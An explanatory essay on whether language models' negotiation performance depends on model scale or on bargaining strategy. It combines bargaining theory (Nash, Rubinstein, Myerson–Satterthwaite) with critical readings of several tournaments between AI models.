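# Does Negotiation Skill in Language Models Come from Scale or from Strategy?

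## What bargaining skill is and what it could depend on

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Given a goal and a counterpart, it can also bargain. It reads an offer, replies, proposes a price, and eventually accepts or walks away. Researchers study this partly because companies increasingly let models act on people's behalf, and partly because the result of a price negotiation can be measured in money.

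The scores vary widely between models, and researchers disagree about why. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) concluded from a tournament between leading models that performance "is not an inherent property of model scale" and depends on how a model behaves. Other researchers find that larger or more capable models strike better deals. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about terms, because "skill" and "scale" each have several meanings.

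### One sale, and the terms for describing it

Suppose someone selling a used bicycle will not take less than $60, and a buyer will pay up to $100. These limits are their reservation prices, and normally each person knows only their own. The range between them is the zone of possible agreement. Any price in this zone leaves both people at least as well off as no sale. The width of the zone, $40, is the surplus, which is the trade's total value to the two of them. If the buyer's limit were $50, the zone would be empty and the right result would be no deal.

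The surplus share is the fraction of that $40 that one side captures. If b is the buyer's reservation price, s the seller's and p the final price, the buyer's share is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's is (p − s)/(b − s). At a price of $75, the buyer gets 25/40, or 62.5%, and the seller gets 15/40, or 37.5%. The shares always add up to one. Dividing by the width of the zone lets a researcher compare bargaining over a bicycle with bargaining over a car. Calculating a share requires both reservation prices, so only the experimenter, who assigned them, can tell how well each bargainer is doing.

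The deal rate is the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement. A high deal rate is a good result only when a zone exists, because a failed negotiation then wastes money that both sides could have had. If the zone is empty, every deal means that somebody paid more than their maximum or sold for less than their minimum. An experiment that mixes the two kinds of negotiation has to report a separate deal rate for each.

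An anchor is an opening offer that pulls later offers, and the final price, towards it. Our seller might open at $150, which is 2.5 times the $60 limit. *First offers as anchors* (Galinsky and Mussweiler, 2001) reports three experiments with human negotiators in which whichever side made the first offer did better, and first offers strongly predicted final prices. Psychologists have two main explanations. People may adjust away from the number they have just heard but stop too early, or a high number may make them think of whatever would justify it, such as the good tyres or the new chain. Even if anchoring also affects language models, neither explanation necessarily applies to them.

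The concession rate is the share of their remaining room that a bargainer gives up each round. If a seller with a $60 limit drops from $150 to $120, they give up $30 of the $90 above their limit, or a third. A seller with the same limit who drops from $90 to $80 also gives up a third. Their asking prices are still $40 apart, so a concession rate is of little use without the opening offer.

So far the only issue is price, which is distributive because every dollar one side gains, the other loses. The two sides could also negotiate delivery. Delivering the bicycle would cost the seller $5 worth of trouble and save the buyer $20 worth. If the seller delivers it and charges $10 more, both come out ahead, and the total surplus grows from $40 to $55. Delivery makes this an integrative negotiation, one where both sides can gain by trading across different priorities. Some issues are compatible,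 meaning that both sides want the same thing but don't know they agree. For example, both might prefer to meet on Saturday. A buyer who works this out can pretend that Saturday is inconvenient and ask for $5 off in return.

### Why no single number measures skill

Suppose three buyers, each willing to pay at most $100, each meet a long series of sellers who will accept no less than $60.

| Buyer's habit | Average price paid | Surplus share | Deal rate | Share × rate |
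| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Takes almost any price below $100 | $98 | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Refuses anything above $65 | $64 | 90% | 30% | 27% |
| Holds out for a while, then settles | $78 | 55% | 95% | 52% |

The buyer who always gives in ranks first by deal rate, while the buyer who fails to get a bicycle seven times out of ten ranks first by surplus share. The last column, which Bergemann and colleagues use for their rankings, is a better measure than either. It is the average share captured over all negotiations, with a failed one counted as zero.

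This score still gives a $4 zone as much weight as a $400 zone. It also doesn't penalize a model for buying when the zone is empty and it should refuse. And the score depends on the opponent as well as the model, since a buyer who does well against a weak seller may do badly against another.

The tradeoff between getting good terms and reaching a deal is well documented in people. *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025) pooled 374 effects from 90 studies with 16,334 participants. Compared with moderate opening offers, ambitious ones improved the terms of the deal by 1.14 standard deviations. They also reduced the likelihood of a deal by 0.42 standard deviations and left the other side less satisfied. The estimate for lost deals is much less certain than the one for terms, because it rests on 13 effects rather than 187.

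That imbalance exists because negotiation researchers have often dropped failed negotiations from their results. Max Bazerman also criticises this habit in *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation. If the failures are left out of the table above, the buyer who refuses anything over $65 looks like the best negotiator of the three. The conflict also exists outside the laboratory. *Understanding the first-offer conundrum*, a study of 26 million eBay negotiations, starts from the problem that a low first offer pulls the price down, but an overly ambitious one risks ending the talks. In a market experiment described in *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All*, people who moved first with extreme offers made lower profits overall because their negotiations took longer and more of them failed.

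### What decides the split between perfect reasoners

Bargaining theory predicts that two perfectly intelligent bargainers will split the surplus evenly in only one special case, which suggests that the outcome depends on more than intelligence.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, described a few conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and proved that only the settlement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains meets them. For the bicycle, the product is (100 − p)(p − 60), which is largest at $80, where the two sides gain equally. But Nash assumed that the two people know each other's preferences fully and are "equal in bargaining skill". The even split comes partly from assuming equal skill, so we can't use the theory to predict what happens when skill is unequal.

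Nash's solution also contains no offers. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, studied two players who take turns proposing a division, where each refusal costs time. A discount factor captures the cost of waiting. At 0.9, a dollar one round from now is worth 90 cents today. Let the first proposer have discount factor d1 and the other player d2. Call x the share the first player keeps when proposing, and y the share the second player keeps when it is their turn. The first player has to offer only as much as waiting is worth to the second, which is d2·y, and so keeps x = 1 − d2·y. By the same reasoning y = 1 − d1·x. Put one equation into the other and the first proposer's share is

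x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2).

Ray's lecture notes *Binding Agreements I* (2006) give a short proof that no other division is possible if each player must be willing to carry out their own threats. Without that requirement, almost any split is possible, because two players who expect a certain division can each refuse to accept less than their share of it.

If the seller of the bicycle makes the first offer and has a discount factor of 0.9 against the buyer's 0.8, the seller's share is 0.2/0.28, or 71%, and the price is about $88.57. Swapping the discount factors reduces the seller's share to 0.1/0.28, or 36%, and the price to about $74.29, even though neither player's skill has changed. The order of offers also matters, though less in this example. If the buyer opens against the patient seller, the seller's share falls from 71% to 64%. As Ray notes, the advantage of going first disappears as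 two equally patient players become very patient. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed more generally that the alternating-offers result approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

Small differences in circumstance can even decide who gets nearly all of the surplus. Rubinstein also worked out the case where each round costs each side a fixed sum. If a round costs the seller $1 and the buyer $2, a seller who makes the first offer takes the whole surplus and sells at $100. If the costs are reversed, the same seller sells at $61.

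In this theory, the other side accepts the first offer, without anchors or gradual concessions, because each player knows everything about the other and can work out where the talks would end. Real haggling needs private limits, but these can also prevent sales that would benefit both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when each side's value is private and independent of the other's, and the ranges of possible values overlap, no voluntary bargaining procedure without an outside subsidy can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $200, the procedure with the largest total gains produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least $50.

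The bicycle, with its gap of $40, fails that test. In one game that reaches this best possible result, both sides name a price at the same moment and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, the seller with a $60 limit asks $90 and the buyer with a $100 limit bids about $83, so there is no deal. The deal rate alone therefore doesn't show how well the two sides reason. Good reasoners can miss a worthwhile sale, as here, while two naive people who told each other their true limits would never miss one.

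Evidence from real markets is consistent with bargaining that reflects both calculation and custom. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, examined 25 million bargaining sequences on eBay and found that players in stronger positions typically got better outcomes, but also that people tended to make offers that split the difference. In tests of language models, the experimenter sets who speaks first, the number of rounds and the penalty for delay, and any of these can give a model an advantage that looks like skill. A fair comparison needs each model to play both buyer and seller, over the same items and against the same opponents.

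### What "scale" can mean

People who say that bigger models bargain better may have any of five quantities in mind.

| Meaning of "scale" | What it is | What else tends to vary with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | The adjustable numbers inside a model | Little, within one family built to one recipe; nearly everything, across companies |
| Training computation | The total arithmetic spent on training | The amount of training text, as well as the parameters |
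| General capability | Results on broad tests or in human preference rankings | Quality of data, later training, writing style |
| Price tier | What a company charges for use of the model | Competition, running costs, profit margins |
| Reasoning budget | How much text a model may write privately before it acts | Cost and delay; the parameters can stay fixed |

Parameter counts give the cleanest comparison of scale when developers publish them, as Alibaba does for its Qwen3 models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Most companies publish neither parameter counts nor training computation for their leading models, so researchers have to compare those models by capability or price, which are looser measures of scale.

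Price is an especially poor guide to scale. Bergemann and colleagues list two OpenAI models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3, at the same price of $2 per million tokens read and $8 per million written (a token is a word or a piece of one). Yet o3 produces long hidden reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI bills that reasoning as output. Two models with the same list price can therefore differ greatly in how much they reason and in what a single negotiation costs. If one of them got better deals, their equal prices would not show that scale is irrelevant.

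### Rival cause or intermediate cause

Scale and strategy are often parts of the same explanation, because a larger model may get better results by choosing a better strategy. Suppose a small model selling the bicycle opens at $90 and ends up at $75, while a larger model from the same family opens at $150 and ends up at $88. If the small model also gets $88 when a researcher forces it to open at $150, the opening offer accounts for the whole difference in price. But only the larger model chose the high opening without help, so scale still affected the price by changing the opening offer.

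Strategy here is an intermediate cause, which statisticians call a mediator. A statistical analysis that includes both the model's size and its opening offer would show an effect for the opening offer but none for size. Size would still matter, because it works through the opening offer, which the analysis holds fixed.

Strategy can also be an alternative to scale as an explanation of bargaining skill. Two models of the same size and general ability may bargain differently because one company trained its model to be more accommodating. Bergemann and colleagues suspect that many bargaining failures come from training objectives that reward fluency and agreeableness, which are useful in an assistant but cost a buyer money.

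A larger model might also do better without changing its strategy, because it loses track of its own limit less often and so is less likely to sell the bicycle for $55. Or size and strategy might share a cause, if companies give their largest models the most careful later training. Comparing finished products from different companies cannot show which of these explanations is right.

Some measures of strategy also overlap with the final price they are meant to explain. A seller who opens at $150 and comes down by $60 has sold at $90, so a finding that sellers who concede less overall sell for more is partly arithmetic. An opening offer is better evidence, because the price is still undecided when the seller makes it. An experiment in which the researcher sets the behaviour and observes its effect on the price is better still.

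### Three claims to test

The dispute contains three separate claims, and different observations would count against each.

The claim that skill rises with scale is best tested on one family of models, built to the same recipe at several sizes, with every size playing both roles against the same opponents. If the average share captured, failures included, stayed flat or fell as the models grew, that would be evidence against the claim, at least for parameters. A small model from one company beating a large model from another would be much weaker evidence, because the two differ in many other ways. The result would need to be stated separately for each meaning of scale, because bargaining could improve with reasoning budget but not with parameters, or the reverse.

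The claim that equally capable models get different bargaining results because of strategy could be wrong in two ways. The differences might disappear once the models swap roles and bargain over the same items, which would leave nothing to explain. Or they might be real but have another cause. If a researcher gave the weaker bargainer the stronger one's opening offers and pace of concession and its results did not change, strategy in the sense of a visible pattern of offers would not be the cause. The cause might instead be how persuasive each model's messages are or how well it judges when the other side has reached its limit. A critic can also always argue that the models were never equally capable, since broad tests are coarse and may miss the ability that bargaining needs.

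Strategy can be changed without changing scale. An experimenter can test this claim by altering a model's instructions or training it further while holding its size fixed. The claim would be weakened if the model's openings and concessions stayed the same, or if they shifted in the first round and then slid back under pressure from the other side. A stronger claim is that such changes also earn the model more money. That claim would fail if the new behaviour won a larger share only by losing as much in failed deals, or if it worked only against the opponent used in training. Even the stronger claim is compatible with skill rising with scale, because a small model that learns to open at $150 may earn much more than it did before and still be beaten by a larger one.

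## Tournaments between leading models

In a round-robin tournament, every model bargains with every other as both buyer and seller, so all of them face the same opponents. Bergemann and colleagues ran one with five models and based their claim that skill is not a matter of scale on the results.

### Five models and 600 items

The five models were o3 and GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google, and DeepSeek-V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Each bought from and sold to all five, including itself, which makes 25 pairings. Every pairing bargained over the same 600 items from Craigslist and Amazon listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The researchers drew each side's secret limit at random from a range around the item's past prices. A zone of possible agreement existed for 400 of the items but not for the other 200.

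A model could make a binding offer only by issuing a command that contained a price, and chat went through a separate command. A program could therefore record every offer, acceptance and refusal without anyone having to judge whether a remark like "I was hoping for something nearer $80" was an offer or just talk.

The seller posted an asking price, the buyer answered, and the two took turns for up to ten rounds. Either could walk away. Unlike in Rubinstein's model, delay did not reduce the payoffs. All five models had the same instructions, which included standard negotiating advice to open ambitiously, make smaller and smaller concessions, and leave if the terms were bad.

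These are the results for the 400 items where a worthwhile deal was possible:

| Model | Surplus share as buyer | Surplus share as seller | Deal rate as buyer | Deal rate as seller |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 96.7% | 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 86.4% | 94.9% |

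The shares cover only completed deals. Counting failed negotiations as zero lowers every share slightly but leaves both rankings unchanged, with o3 first and Gemini 2.5 Pro second in each role.

The averages don't show how much each model's result depended on its opponent. The next table gives the buyer's share in each pairing, and the seller took the rest.

| Buyer | from o3 | from Gemini Pro | from GPT-4.1 | from Gemini Flash | from DeepSeek |
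| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 32.3% | 33.4% | 55.5% | 53.0% | 61.8% |
| Gemini Pro | 28.8% | 36.6% | 49.9% | 50.6% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek | 22.5% | 26.5% | 40.4% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.6% | 23.4% | 38.9% | 41.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini Flash | 11.6% | 16.8% | 26.8% | 29.8% | 36.5% |

At these rates, if the limits for the bicycle were $60 and $100, Flash would pay o3 about $95, and o3 would pay DeepSeek about $75.

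Sellers took more than half of the surplus in 20 of the 25 pairings. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the seller naming a price first. But the split was almost even when DeepSeek bargained with itself, while o3 kept 68% when selling to itself. Naming the first price seems to help some models much more than others.

### How the winners played

As a seller, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average, while the other four opened at between 1.97 and 2.14 times. For the bicycle, that means asking $182 rather than $118 to $128. o3 then conceded faster than any other seller, giving up 55% of the remaining gap between its price and its cost each round. A first concession of that size would take it from $182 to $115, roughly where the others started.

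Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a high anchor followed by measured concessions works best. They also see this strategy as a way to charge each buyer the most it will pay, since o3 took 88% of the surplus from Flash but only 68% from another copy of o3. However, both buyers bargained over the same items, so the difference reflects how hard each buyer resisted, not how much the item was worth to it.

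When people negotiate, ambitious opening offers improve the terms but lose deals, yet o3 had the highest deal rate as both buyer and seller. As a seller, it led GPT-4.1 by only 0.4 percentage points, or about eight negotiations in 2,000, but it is still surprising that asking for three times its cost lost it no more deals than asking for twice its cost. The rules may have helped, because with ten rounds and no penalty for using them, an extreme first price does little harm as long as the buyer stays to answer it.

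Gemini 2.5 Pro sold almost as well with a quite different strategy. It opened at 2.06 times cost, practically the same as GPT-4.1, but captured 73% of the surplus, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1. It gave up only 43% of its remaining room per round, the least of any seller, and its negotiations lasted about a round longer than GPT-4.1's. The two best sellers therefore had the fastest and slowest concession rates of the five, so concession rate alone could not have identified them.

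The pattern is clearer among buyers. From slowest concession rate to fastest, the order is o3, Gemini Pro, DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Flash, which is also their order by surplus share. Some of this match is arithmetic, since concessions partly determine the final price. Bergemann and colleagues also describe Flash as a timid opener, but their figures don't support this. Its first counter-offer cut 37% off the asking price, third of the five and close behind Gemini Pro at 40% and o3 at 39%. Flash stood out in the later rounds, when it gave up 67% of its remaining room per round. It finished in 5.7 rounds, sooner than any other buyer. It also failed to reach a deal more often than any other buyer, so conceding quickly didn't win it more agreements.

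The researchers then sorted the items into five groups by the model's own limit, from lowest to highest. As a buyer, o3 took between 44% and 50% of the surplus in every group and closed at least 97% of its deals. Flash took 17% in the cheapest group and 30% in the most expensive. Bergemann and colleagues treat consistency across groups as a mark of strategic competence. They argue that a weak buyer does passably on expensive items only because the bargaining zone is wide enough to absorb its mistakes. That fits Flash, but other models were consistent and still did worse than o3. DeepSeek's share as a buyer varied by just 6.4 points between groups, against 6.1 for o3, yet it captured 12 points less on average. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent seller and finished 19 points behind o3.

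On the 200 items with no zone of possible agreement, most models rightly walked away nearly every time. The exceptions were mainly sellers facing o3. GPT-4.1 sold to o3 below its own limit 11.5% of the time, and Flash did so 9.5% of the time. With any other buyer, the average rate was 0.4% or lower. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a strong buyer wearing down weak sellers. DeepSeek doesn't fit that account, because it got the worst prices of any seller when a zone existed but sold to o3 below its limit only once in 200 attempts. Sticking to a limit and getting a good price above it look like separate abilities. The surplus shares measure only the second, so they make GPT-4.1 look like a safer seller than it was.

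### Whether the results rule out scale

Just before drawing their conclusion about scale, Bergemann and colleagues note that the division of surplus varied by up to 50 percentage points across models. That figure compares a sale in which Flash paid o3 $95 for a bicycle with one in which o3 paid DeepSeek $75, so both the buyer and the seller differ. Flash paid DeepSeek about $85, which means half of the 50 points came from changing the seller. When the best and worst buyers face the same five sellers, the gap between them is 23 points.

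Twenty-three points is still a lot of money, but it isn't evidence against scale. DeepSeek is the only one of the five models whose size is public, so we can't tell from the tournament whether larger models negotiate better.

The limited indirect evidence favors scale. The two winners are both strong general reasoners. Google offers Gemini 2.5 Pro as a more capable model than Flash, at about four times the price, and Pro captured 21 points more than Flash as a buyer and 15 more as a seller. If both roles count equally, the three models priced at $8 or more per million output tokens finished ahead of the two priced at $2.50 or less. This evidence is weak because it covers only five models and price is a poor proxy for size, but it points the opposite way from the researchers' conclusion.

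The link between strategy and results is also only a correlation. Nobody tested whether the results would reverse if o3 opened at twice its cost and GPT-4.1 at three times. The high opening might be why o3 does well as a seller, or it might just accompany a better ability to detect when a buyer is near its limit. Even if the opening fully explains the results, it could be an intermediate cause, because o3 might open high as a result of being the more capable model.

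The bottom three models rank differently as buyers than as sellers, which supports the researchers. If bargaining were a single ability that grew with scale, the order should be the same in both roles. DeepSeek beat Flash by 11 points as a buyer but lost to it by 8 as a seller. These scores are averages over up to 2,000 negotiations each, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences.

The models also played differently despite reading identical advice. Advised to "open ambitiously", o3 asked for three times its cost, while the others asked for about twice theirs. So the differences come from the models rather than the instructions, although a defender of scale could reply that a larger model should be better at using advice.

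This shows that something other than general ability affects the results, at least among the three weaker models, but it doesn't rule out an effect of scale. The researchers later trained two small models to bargain, which is a better test of whether behaviour can change while size stays fixed.

### Six models and a single price range

Another tournament, with a partly different set of models, gives a similar ranking. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) reused a set of bargaining games called NegotiationArena to test Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the buyer–seller game, the seller's limit was always 40 units of play money and the buyer's 60. Each model played 20 games in each role against each of the six models, including itself, for a total of 120 games as buyer and 120 as seller.

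Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest combined payoff and was the only model that tended to out-earn its opponents as both buyer and seller. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a clearly weaker buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles. In a separate game, one player proposes how to divide a resource, and both get nothing if they can't agree. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 83 units on average when it made proposals to GPT-4.1 mini.

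Ríos and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on scaling alone to produce rational negotiators. They dispute the idea that more capable models will converge on one unbiased way of bargaining, and their six models clearly hadn't converged. But they also report that stronger models consistently took more from weaker ones, which is evidence that capability improves a model's results even if it doesn't make models bargain alike.

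GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini reportedly have very similar scores on general benchmarks but very different results in the tournament. This is evidence against benchmark scores as a predictor of bargaining skill, but not against size, since the mini is the smaller version of the same product. If the two models really are as equally capable as the benchmarks indicate, the mini negotiates poorly either because shrinking a model damages a skill that broad tests miss, or because OpenAI trained the two differently.

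A weakness of this design, which the larger tournament avoided, is that all the games in the main comparison had the same narrow zone, from 40 to 60. When the researchers had models play against themselves with zones of different widths, sellers did better in narrow zones and buyers in wide ones. The advantage switched at a width of about 50 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A ranking from a zone 20 wide might therefore not hold for one 80 wide. The models also tended to open at round numbers, especially 50, which is the midpoint of the zone, so a seller who opens there cannot get more than half of the surplus.

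The same habit makes the study's best-known results, on anchoring, harder to interpret. In 100 games of each model against itself, with varying limits, the opening price closely predicted the final price. The rank correlation was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The researchers calculated these correlations from each price's position within the zone. A seller who always opened at 50 and settled at 48, whatever the two limits were, would therefore produce a correlation close to 1, because both positions would rise and fall together as the limits changed. Opening prices may well have influenced final prices in these games, but the correlation overstates the evidence for this.

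### Separating the size of a deal from its division

In both tournaments, the two sides could only divide a fixed sum. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used a supply-chain problem in which the two sides could also change the size of the sum. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether to expect demand of about 80 units or about 40. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment. The quantity determines how much profit there is, and the payment determines how they split it, so researchers can score a model separately on creating value and on claiming it.

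The researchers tested nine models, with a flagship, a middle and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. To isolate what the model itself contributes, they used a factorial design, running every combination of two levels of demand, two possible first proposers and four pairs of discount factors. Each model went through all 16 combinations 15 times, for 2,160 negotiations. Further experiments brought the total to 9,840.

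Better models created more value. The flagships realised 98.9% of the possible profit, the middle models 96.4% and the baseline models 91.0%. One side agreed to lose money in 19.2% of the baseline models' deals, 0.6% of the middle models' and none of the flagships'. Two older models that don't reason before answering, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, accounted for most of the loss-making deals. Since the baseline models are also a generation older, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of size, age and reasoning.

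Alibaba's Qwen3 family comes closer to a pure test of size. The rate of loss-making deals fell from 5.4% for the 14-billion-parameter model to 1.7% for the 32-billion-parameter model and zero for the larger flagship, Qwen3-Max, whose size is undisclosed. The share of possible profit realised rose from 94.1% to 98.7%.

How the two sides divided the profit seemed to depend much more on their discount factors than on the model's tier. Liang and Xu calculate that tier accounts for 66% of the explained variation in value created but only 8% of the explained variation in how it was divided, while the discount factors account for 90% of the latter. Buyers took 71% of the profit on average when they were patient and the seller wasn't, and 40% when the reverse was true. Bargaining theory predicts a difference in the same direction but a much larger one, with buyers taking about 91% and 13%.

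These percentages are shares of the variation explained by the four factors in the analysis, which together explain only 7% of the variation in value created and 15% of the variation in its division. The model's maker wasn't one of the four. In these 2,160 negotiations, every model bargained with a copy of itself. If a better model is better at both buying and selling, the improvements cancel out and the split doesn't change. We therefore can't infer from the 8% whether a capable model would beat a weaker one.

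The same problem affects a side experiment, in which the researchers doubled the retail price. As a buyer, GPT-4o-mini earned $3,349 per sound deal, while the flagship GPT-5.2 earned $2,059. Liang and Xu suggest that the more capable buyer might not get a firm the most value. But each model bought from a copy of itself, so GPT-4o-mini faced an easier opponent, which could explain the whole difference.

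When models of different strength met, the stronger one won. GPT-5.2 played the smaller GPT-5-mini as both seller and buyer. It gave up 35% of the profit when selling and took 52% when buying. GPT-5.2 always did better than GPT-5-mini did in the same role against the same opponent, by 3 to 14 points. As a seller, it also held out about half a round longer. This matches Gemini Pro's lead over Flash, and both comparisons are between models from the same company.

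The pattern changes when models from different companies bargain with each other. Liang and Xu also had the three flagships play each other, 240 times for each combination of buyer and seller. Together with each flagship's games against itself, these form a small round-robin. The figures are the buyer's share of the profit.

| Buyer | from GPT-5.2 | from Gemini 3 Pro | from Qwen3-Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
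| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 43.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.3% | 53.9% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.1% | 61.2% | 91.4% |

Liang and Xu call Gemini 3 Pro the strongest of the three in these mixed pairings because it took 67% on average when buying from the other two. But that average includes purchases from Qwen3-Max, which is by far the weakest seller and ranks last against every buyer. Qwen3-Max's own buying average gets no such boost, since it never buys from itself in a mixed pairing. Against each of the three sellers, Qwen3-Max is the best buyer and GPT-5.2 is the worst. GPT-5.2 is roughly level with Gemini 3 Pro as a seller. Gemini 3 Pro comes out ahead only if buying and selling count equally.

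All three flagships found nearly all the available profit when playing themselves, yet the best buyer was the worst seller by a wide margin. A single scale of ability, whether size or general intelligence, can't produce that result, so it is better evidence for the importance of behaviour than anything in the five-model tournament. Persuasive language doesn't seem to be the cause. When each model could exchange only numbers with its copy, Qwen3-Max's share as a buyer went from 91.4% to 91.0%, and GPT-5.2's from 37.9% to 40.5%. The cause is probably some difference in how the companies train their models, but the experiment can't identify that difference.

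When GPT-5.2 negotiated against itself, raising its reasoning effort from low to high shortened negotiations from 2.95 rounds to 2.53 but had no statistically clear effect on how the two sides split the profit. Both sides got the extra reasoning, so this doesn't show what would happen if only one of them had it.

### Newer models

The five models in the Bergemann tournament date from 2025, as do GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, so all of them were old by the end of 2026. Studies of newer models use designs that are harder to compare.

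*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) has 18 models run a simulated business for a year, which includes haggling with simulated suppliers. Accepting a supplier's first quote scores 0.50, and pushing the price down to the supplier's cost would score 1. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 0.81, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did worst with 0.60. The choice of model affected the score about four times as much as which of the six types of supplier it faced. Nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so a model couldn't gain much by being easier to agree with. The models never bargained with each other, so the scores measure how well each one exploits a fixed set of simulated suppliers, not how it would fare against another model.

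*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with conventional negotiating programs in a simulated freight market. Shippers and carriers bargained over many loads at once, and a matching procedure then decided which of the agreed deals went ahead. The study included nine open language models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, but none of the leading commercial models. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest conventional programs, the language models lost 32 by a statistically significant margin and won none. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, made the highest raw profit of the twelve participants on the shippers' side, but the difference could have been chance. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with the same number of parameters secured a match only 2.5% of the time because its slow reasoning kept running into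 the 90-second time limit. On this evidence, a large model can lose to a much simpler program built for the task.

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) had the most recent leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play both buyer and seller in a contracting game. The seller can spend $8,000 on adapting a machine for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. After spending the money, the seller does better to accept almost any price than to refuse, so a seller who thinks ahead won't spend it. The investment is safe only under a contract that lets the buyer choose between paying a set price and going without the machine.

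Both models played almost exactly as the theory predicts. As sellers, they invested in all 288 games with the safe contract and in none of the 864 games where the buyer was free to name a price afterwards. Human players in an earlier laboratory experiment often invested even when the theory predicted they wouldn't, including in 67% of pairs under one of the unsafe contracts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which Yao and colleagues tested against GPT-6.1 Sol, followed the same pattern as the other two models.

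So models from three companies can converge completely when they can calculate the answer to a game, which is the opposite of what Ríos and colleagues saw in haggling. But this game states both sides' payoffs openly and allows only one offer. The models don't have to guess a hidden limit or pace a series of concessions, the parts of bargaining where o3 and Flash had differed most.

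## Comparisons across model size, general capability and reasoning time

Models from different companies differ in size, training data and much else, so a tournament between them can't show which difference affected the result. Some researchers have instead ranked many models by general capability, number of parameters or reasoning budget, and checked whether bargaining results improve as that measure increases. The findings vary between measures, and between studies of the same measure, partly because researchers score bargaining differently.

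### Thirty models ranked by general capability

*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 5,000 games played by over 30 models. The models divided up items, negotiated treaties, or decided together which shared projects to fund. The researchers varied how strongly the players' interests conflicted and the number of players, up to ten.

They measured capability mainly by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. By April 2025 the site had logged over 3 million comparisons covering more than 400 models, according to Maureen Zhang of Contrary Research. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's, based on the model's strength. The chance that model A beats model B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. *Scaling Laws for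 a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains that the rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of strength. A model with a 400-point lead is ten times as strong as its opponent and should win 10 votes out of 11, while one with a 100-point lead is 1.78 times as strong and should win 64% of votes.

A model rated 100 points below another still wins more than a third of the time, and voters judge answers to ordinary requests, not deals. If highly rated models bargain better, that is evidence about general capability but not about size.

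Measuring whether strong models take advantage of weak ones requires a definition of a fair result. An earlier version of the work, a Princeton senior thesis also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses an exploitation index that compares what each player got with what they would have got under a fairness rule. For items and treaties, the rule is Nash's solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. For shared projects, it is Lindahl cost sharing, in which people pay in line with how much they benefit. If a $100 bench is worth $120 to one neighbour and $80 to another, they would pay $60 and $40 under a proportional split. If the first neighbour persuades the second to pay half, the first does $10 better than the fair baseline.

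Zhang and colleagues found that more capable models raised the joint total but also took more from weaker opponents. Suppose two weak models find 80 points of value in a game worth 100 and take 40 each. One of them then faces a strong model, and together they find all 100. If the strong model takes 55, the weaker one gets 45, which is more than before. If the strong model takes 65, the weaker one gets only 35, even though the total is larger. Zhang and colleagues report that the change from fair to exploitative play occurs within the range of current leading models, and warn that choosing a more capable model doesn't guarantee an improvement for everyone.

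These findings give the direction of the effect but not its size, and a reliable trend can still be too small to affect anyone's choice of model. The trend also has exceptions. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports, in another version of its abstract, that results no longer rose steadily with capability when competition was high.

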